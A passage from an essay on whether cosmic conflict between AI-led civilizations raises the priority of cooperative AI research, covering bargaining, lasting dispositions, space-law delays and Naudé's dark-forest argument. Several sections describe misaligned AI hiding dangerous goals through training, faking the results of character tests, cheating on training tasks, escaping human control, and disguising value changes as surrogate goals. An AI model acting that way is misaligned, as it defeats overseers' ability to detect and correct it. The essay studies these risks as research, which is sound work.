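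A later launch can also replace an earlier one if its probes are much faster. Probes at 0.9 of light speed that leave 1,000 years after probes at half light speed will overtake them 2,250 years after the first launch. Probes travelling at 0.99 of light speed face little risk of being overtaken. Because the universe is expanding, signals sent too late will never reach the most distant probes.

### When technical work could matter

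According to Clifton and colleagues, technical work on AI conflict can make a difference only if two conditions both hold. They were considering conflicts among AI systems generally, including wars between civilizations.

One condition is that advanced AI systems won't always avoid conflicts that destroy things we value. They might all prefer some other outcome but fail to reach it, or at least one of them might prefer the conflict to any available deal.

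The other condition concerns *intent alignment*, which means that an AI tries to do what its overseers want. Separate work on conflict can add to work on intent alignment only if aligned systems might still fight wars that their overseers wouldn't endorse on reflection, or if we can make even a misaligned system less dangerous.

Clifton gives several reasons why very capable AI systems might still fight. The table applies them to a distant first contact.

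| Reason for conflict | Soon after AGI | At a distant first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Making a system easier to inspect takes time, and a rival may get ahead | Plausible | Unlikely, since each side has had ages to prepare |
| Systems can start wars before they can examine each other's code | Plausible | Unlikely |
| A civilization's willingness to fight is too complicated to prove | Possible | Possible, and perhaps harder to overcome |
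| The two sides have made incompatible commitments | Possible | Possible |
| One side is spiteful, unforgiving or drawn to risk | Possible | Possible, if it inherited the trait |

The objection that successors will solve the problem is strong for the top two rows. Better bargaining theory written today would add little to what a mature civilization could work out for itself. The third row may reflect a limit on computation, which no training we do now will remove. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing a civilization is to fight might be to run simulations of it that require a lot of computation.

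Work done today could therefore affect a distant meeting mainly through AI systems' commitments and preferences. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful or unforgiving that, by its own standards, it would lose nothing by going to war. Milder forms of these traits are more plausible, and they still matter because an AI that has them will accept fewer settlements.

Intent alignment might not be enough at such a distance. An aligned AI would normally check with its overseers before doing anything irreversible, but an AI at the frontier can't wait 200 million years for an answer. It would have to rely on what it took with it, including any misunderstanding of what its makers wanted.

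Work on conflict could also help if alignment fails. At some point in training, a misaligned AI may start to behave well only because this serves its hidden goals. Further training may then teach it to hide a dangerous goal without removing it. Clifton and colleagues suggest that broad changes to training before that point could make the AI less spiteful or less drawn to risk. Developers might be able to do this even if they cannot choose exactly what the AI wants, for example by not rewarding it for doing better than other systems.

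### What experiments on current models can tell us

There is some evidence from current models that training can affect behaviour beyond the training task. When Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond to threats to burn money, the models' behaviour also changed in scenarios without threats. Researchers also trained small models to be cautious, and that caution carried over to unfamiliar settings. A developer might therefore influence how an AI behaves at first contact, deliberately or by accident, without training it on that situation.

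There is less reason to expect a trait to last when nobody is trying to preserve it. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests of attitudes to risk, GPT-5.6 was about a fifth as cautious as GPT-4.1. OpenAI may not have tried to preserve that caution, so the result doesn't show that preserving it is hard. The tests also don't identify which changes in training caused the shift.

A trait can also persist in ordinary situations and fail in extreme ones, as GPT-5.2's restraint did when Payne's war games had a deadline.

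These results are far from showing that a disposition trained today would affect a meeting between civilizations. The trait would have to survive retraining by developers with other priorities, then persist in systems that can rewrite themselves, and also govern a decision unlike any in the tests. None of these experiments let a model design its successor and then checked what the successor had inherited. Researchers could try this on a small scale by having a model write the training data for its replacement. They could repeat the process ten times and measure the trait after each round.

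### Keeping choices open

Early mistakes could also last, so someone who doubts that we know the right way to bargain with aliens might prefer to leave the decision to wiser successors. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying the large-scale settlement of space and making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. Unless renewed, a law might lapse after 20 years. It might instead lapse after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation, since a great deal could change within 20 years if AI did most of the thinking.

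A rule for how AI systems make demands could have an end date, so that a tactic meant for a dispute on Earth wouldn't bind the systems that meet another civilization. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent for temporary terms. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started after five years, and the result came into force four years later. Forethought notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

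Waiting to launch probes would sacrifice very little. Finnveden's estimates imply that the amount of space that probes can reach shrinks by about a fifth of a billionth each year, so a delay of 1,000 years would lose about 0.00002% of it, or one galaxy in five million. Getting everyone to wait is the hard part, because a single group that launched early could claim most of what the others had left unclaimed. Forethought suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks this clause might meet little resistance now, while such travel seems remote.

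Keeping every choice open is also risky, because a civilization that can always change its values might change them for the worse and then make the new ones permanent. The lock-in report suggests that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

A civilization that can revise anything will have trouble making binding promises, because they require it to give up the freedom to change its mind. It could leave its demands and ideas of fairness open to revision until contact, while keeping the ability to bind itself once it knows whom it is dealing with. But fast-moving frontiers leave time for only a few messages, so it would need to decide in advance which promises it was willing to make permanent.

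## Does the prospect of cosmic conflict raise the priority of cooperative AI research?

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes with other agents, including people. Its researchers usually justify it by much nearer-term benefits, but it might also help prevent a war hundreds of millions of years from now if some habits that AI systems learn today could last until first contact.

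### What the field does

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's founding agenda, which is to make AI systems better at understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. In one example, a car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car may make room for it, but only if the first car can commit to moving on and not staying in the gap. Dafoe and colleagues also mention pandemics, climate change and nuclear war to show how valuable better cooperation could be, although they don't expect the field to start with these problems.

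*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may fight, and systems that ought to compete may collude. AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle, yet developers mostly test each system alone. Aligning every system with its owner wouldn't rule out conflict, because two AI systems perfectly loyal to rival countries can still go to war.

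The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, published the work by Hammond and colleagues as its first technical report. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million each for work on realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to oversee agents after their release. The foundation's stated reason is that agents with different owners are starting to interact on shared digital infrastructure.

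Taylor writes in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the Center on Long-Term Risk worries mainly about AI systems deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with one another. One of the Center's two current research programmes is on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in bargaining that leave every side at least as well off. The other is on how harmful traits arise in language models. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* emphasizes spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The Center chose to study harmful traits partly because no single path to catastrophe stands out, so it wants lessons that would apply to many.

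The Center on Long-Term Risk comes closest to studying distant civilizations in its research on *acausal trade*, in which agents that can't communicate help each other because each expects the other to reason the same way. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in such trades. But this research covers a different problem from first contact, because two civilizations at a shared border can send each other messages and weapons.

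### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that cosmic conflict should raise the priority of this work needs six premises:

1. AI systems from Earth will expand and meet another civilization.
2. The meeting could lead to a serious conflict, even though both sides are extremely capable.
3. The conflict would destroy a large share of what we value.
4. Some of the bargaining dispositions that we give AI systems soon will last until the meeting and still affect what happens.
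5. Researchers can tell which dispositions would help, and can produce them.
6. Nobody would do the same work anyway for other reasons.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI systems will be retrained and will revise themselves so much before first contact. The fifth is also weak, since a trait that helps in one negotiation may be harmful in another. The sixth is false for much of the field, where researchers already have good reasons to study conflicts on Earth.

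The table puts invented numbers on the first four premises. Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises hold.

| Premise | Doubtful view | Favourable view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a meeting | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that it leads to serious conflict | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the future's value that the conflict destroys | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that today's dispositions last and matter | 0.1% | 50% |
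| Product | 0.000125% | 6.25% |

Suppose that conflict between AI systems on Earth has a 1% chance of ruining the whole future. A research project would reduce this danger and the cosmic one by the same proportion, as long as its effects last. On the doubtful view, reducing the cosmic danger adds about 0.01% to the project's value. On the favourable view, it is worth six times as much as reducing the danger on Earth.

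The two products differ by a factor of 50,000, and the premise about lasting dispositions accounts for a factor of 500. With a 0.1% chance that dispositions last and the favourable numbers for everything else, the cosmic motive adds only about 1%. Better evidence on whether AI systems pass on their traits would therefore help settle the question more than better estimates of where aliens are.

A war that wrecked civilization before it left Earth would also lose the galaxies at stake in a cosmic conflict, so the size of those stakes doesn't by itself make preventing cosmic conflict the stronger reason for cooperative AI research. Giving extra weight to suffering doesn't clearly favour that reason either, because Earth's own AI systems could also threaten one another with suffering and carry out the threats.

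### If alignment fails

Lukas Finnveden has proposed a project for the case in which humans lose control of AI. Even if we can't give an AI our goals, we might still influence how it treats others of similar power, such as humans who still have a chance of resisting, other misaligned AI systems on Earth, or aliens. He wants them to end up better off, by their own standards, from interacting with the AI, mainly through deals that also benefit it.

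Finnveden suggests that a misaligned AI would be less dangerous to others if it had no spite and if each extra galaxy mattered less to it than the one before. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar AIs choose elsewhere may also have more reason to cooperate. He thinks a mild desire for retribution might be acceptable, or even good, if it discouraged bad behaviour without escalating disputes.

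Preventing a war between a misaligned AI and aliens could still matter because some aliens, perhaps only a small share, may want much the same things as we do. Suppose the war would ruin 20,000 galaxies on each side. One alien neighbour in ten would use its galaxies as well as we would, and the other nine, like the AI, would produce nothing of value. Preventing the war would then save 2,000 useful galaxies on average. If the AI were aligned, the average would be 22,000, because the AI's own galaxies would count as well.

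More is at stake in a war if alignment succeeds, but an aligned civilization could also spend millions of years looking for flaws in how its AI systems bargain and correcting them. A spiteful AI that had escaped human control would have no reason to remove its own spite. Early research on cooperation therefore makes more difference if alignment fails, but there is less to save in that case, unless the war would also create suffering, which would be bad whoever owned the galaxies.

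The proposal depends on being able to influence an AI's character without controlling its goals. Experiments show that training can change a model's character by accident. In research that the Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects in as many as half of cases. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time after being trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture.

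Researchers can also reduce this effect with *inoculation prompting*. They train the model on examples with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If a model sees spiteful examples only after an instruction to be spiteful, training is less likely to make it spiteful in general. But Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues found that similar instructions could still bring out the unwanted trait later. They reduced the problem by also training on safe examples with a variety of other instructions. A trait that stays hidden until something unusual triggers it would be especially dangerous at first contact.

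Finnveden doubts that simple retraining would be enough. Developers can't easily show an AI the strange situations it would face after escaping their control, and if alignment has failed, the simplest methods have probably failed already. As a last resort, he suggests training several models under different conditions and releasing the one with the best character. He calls this a desperate measure with a large chance of failure, partly because the models might guess what the tests were for and fake the results.

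### The same work, with results sooner

Conflict between AI systems on Earth would justify much of this research even if we were alone in the universe. Nobody alive today will learn whether training meant to remove spite from AI agents helped at first contact, but a developer can measure within weeks whether it leads agents to settle more of their disputes. If the developer is wrong about what makes agents peaceful, other people can find and correct the mistake.

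Some of the work would be much less useful at a distant border, though.

| Kind of work | Use on Earth | Use at first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing spite | Fewer disputes turn into fights | The same, if the change lasts |
| Protocols for identity and reputation | Agents can check whom they are dealing with | Little, because the neighbour has no shared records |
| Human oversight | People can stop a dangerous decision | Almost none, because home is too far away |
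| Safe Pareto improvements | Failed bargaining does less harm | The same, if each side can verify what the other has done |
| Cooperation with unfamiliar agents | Useful when agents come from different developers | Essential |

Three of the four areas in the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call concern networks of agents, the infrastructure they share and the people who oversee them. Research in these areas would help make the next few decades safer, but a civilization from another part of the universe would not belong to those networks, use that infrastructure or answer to those people.

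Research on lasting dispositions could also be useful if there are no aliens. As Earth's civilization spread, its colonies would lose touch with one another and might come to want different things. Two of them could then meet almost as strangers and need the same restraint towards each other. Researchers therefore have a reason to study bargaining over cosmic distances even if the first premise is false.

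### What the cosmic motive would change

Someone who took the cosmic motive seriously would put more effort into studying whether traits survive when AI systems design their successors. Finnveden suggests giving language models surrogate goals (harmless targets meant to attract threats) and testing whether the models try to keep them when they modify themselves or build new systems. A surrogate goal that disappeared at the first redesign would be useless at first contact, though it might still help with a dispute on Earth next year.

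Researchers would also need to study negotiations between agents with no shared history. Today's language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may find the same solutions obvious. A test with two such models could make cooperation look easier than it would be with aliens. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating AI systems with a variety of partners and studying how agents coordinate after very little contact. For a harder test, researchers could train two groups of agents in separate simulated worlds, each with its own language and idea of fairness, and let the groups exchange only three messages before they had to divide a territory.

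Resisting threats would also matter more. On Earth, a victim of extortion may be able to call on courts, allies or the police. A civilization at a distant frontier would have to rely on policies it already had, and developers could accidentally rule out some of the best ones.

DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who try to keep an AI under control by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. An AI at a distant frontier would be in much the same position. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans. But the exception must be narrow, because a misaligned AI might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

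DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and wants to prevent early mistakes that would keep them from doing so. This modest aim suits the cosmic case well because researchers today don't have to work out how to bargain with aliens if they can avoid taking options away from successors who will understand the problem better.

### When better cooperation makes things worse

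Dafoe and colleagues warn that some of the skills needed for cooperation are closely related to those used for coercion. Commitment is the clearest case. Suppose civilization B demands 100 galaxies from civilization A and threatens harm that A considers as bad as losing 300. If A thinks there is only a 20% chance that B would carry out the threat, refusing means an average loss of 60 galaxies, which is less than the 100 demanded, so A refuses. If B can prove that it will carry out the threat, refusing means a loss of 300, and A does better to give in. B could use the same method of proof to make a credible promise to keep the peace.

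Hammond and colleagues list limits on agents' power to make commitments as a research direction, along with ways for agents to inspect and simulate each other. Researchers could also favour methods that help with promises more than threats. This is difficult because a method that binds an agent to its promises usually binds it to its threats too.

An AI trained to be accommodating is easy to exploit, as is an overly cautious one. Either might accept a lopsided settlement in its neighbour's favour. An observer who didn't mind which side held the galaxies might still welcome that settlement because it avoids a war, but the result would be bad if the neighbour used its galaxies to cause suffering.

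Accommodating AI systems might not survive until first contact. Suppose they start with half the resources on Earth, and AI systems that bargain hard hold the other half. If the ratio of the accommodating systems' resources to the hard bargainers' falls by 5% in each round of competition, the accommodating systems will hold only about 7% of the total after 50 rounds. The successors that reached other galaxies would then mostly come from the hard bargainers. Developers who want a disposition to last need one that prevents destructive fights without giving much away in ordinary disputes.

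Safe Pareto improvements are attractive because they leave each side's demands unchanged. Lower demands would invite exploitation, and higher ones would make conflict more likely. However, DiGiovanni warns that trying to promote even these methods could have large, harmful side effects, so he plans to focus on clear mistakes in models' reasoning rather than their general style of bargaining.

Work on cooperation also uses people and money that could go to alignment. An unaligned AI could take over within decades, whereas a distant war might never happen. Someone who gives happiness and suffering similar weight will therefore usually see alignment as the better use of a researcher who could do either. Someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering might favor cooperation instead, because threats are one of the more plausible ways for an otherwise indifferent AI to cause it.

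The choice isn't always between cooperative AI research and alignment research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's annual review, researchers at Anthropic found that inoculation prompting helps prevent AI systems from cheating on their training tasks and becoming more broadly misaligned as a result. Work on spite could bring similar benefits. The Center was seeking $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, which is small compared with what AI developers spend. A little extra money could matter for questions that have almost no other funding, such as how traits survive repeated redesign.

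### Should a dark forest make us hurry?

The economist Naudé (2023) starts from the danger of hostile aliens and reaches a very different conclusion, that speeding up AI development may be a wise precaution. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, which might destroy us because it fears us, as in the dark forest, or because it wants our resources before we can expand. He thinks we may need AI to detect and resist such a civilization. He also calls for sustained economic growth and more research into why we see no aliens.

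Naudé's case for expecting an attack is weak. In the game he uses, a civilization gains something by destroying another, and its strike never fails, uses no resources and provokes no retaliation. Striking first is therefore always the best choice in that game. It often isn't if the target can survive and retaliate, or if the attacker has to consider unseen witnesses. He also acknowledges that AI civilizations may not see one another as threats and might prefer to collaborate or stay apart.

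The timing is a bigger problem. Naudé cites Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If a hostile one were equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance of it arriving in a particular decade would be 1 in 50 million. Getting advanced AI ten years sooner could therefore reduce the risk by at most 1 in 50 million. If the rush raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, it would do more harm than good.

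Developing AI faster would probably do little to protect us even if hostile civilizations were much closer. If one arrived every million years on average, the chance of an arrival in a given decade would be only about 1 in 100,000. The newcomers could also be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, in which case ten extra years of AI development would hardly help.

Delaying expansion by ten years would also put very little of the universe out of reach, so a delay that made AI even slightly safer could easily be worth it.

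Naudé's argument is stronger when he compares building advanced AI with never building it. He points out that humanity might eventually face an alien AI, and that having its own AI would give it at least a small chance of survival. This is a reason not to give up advanced AI forever. It doesn't show that we should build it in 2030 instead of 2040, because either date would leave nearly 500 million years to prepare.

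His practical recommendations are also hard to follow together. He wants humanity to gain the technology to spread through the galaxy, but he repeats other researchers' warning to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. We could avoid looking like one while developing the technology, but not once we started settling and transforming other star systems.

His call for more research into why we see no alien civilizations fits the evidence better. Looking for them without sending signals carries little risk and could change our estimate of how likely we are to meet one. The fear of hostile aliens could also give humans and AI systems a reason to stay on good terms, if each could contribute to their common defence. But a very advanced AI might not need human help, so this fear would be a poor substitute for alignment.

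### When the added priority is large, small or negative

The table shows how much the prospect of cosmic conflict adds to the priority of cooperative AI research under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Added priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting is likely, today's dispositions have a good chance of lasting, and researchers know which ones help | Large | Early training could affect how whole civilizations bargain |
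| Alignment fails, the AI keeps its early character, and some neighbours share our values or could suffer in a war | Large for work on spite and threats | The AI would have no reason to correct these traits itself |
| Earth's civilization will probably never meet another | Small | Only conflicts on Earth and among its own colonies remain |
| Mature AI systems redesign how they bargain from first principles | Small | They would replace whatever we gave them |
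| Research on conflicts on Earth already covers the same questions | Small | The cosmic motive changes little of what anyone does |
| The research mainly helps AI systems to make believable threats | Negative | Extortion becomes easier |
| The research makes our AI accommodating, and its neighbours would use their galaxies to cause suffering | Negative | Those neighbours gain territory |
| Dispositions almost never last, and the work takes researchers away from alignment | Negative | Alignment loses effort, and first contact is no safer |
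| Fear of aliens persuades developers to build AI faster | Negative | The danger from rushed AI grows by more than the danger from aliens shrinks |
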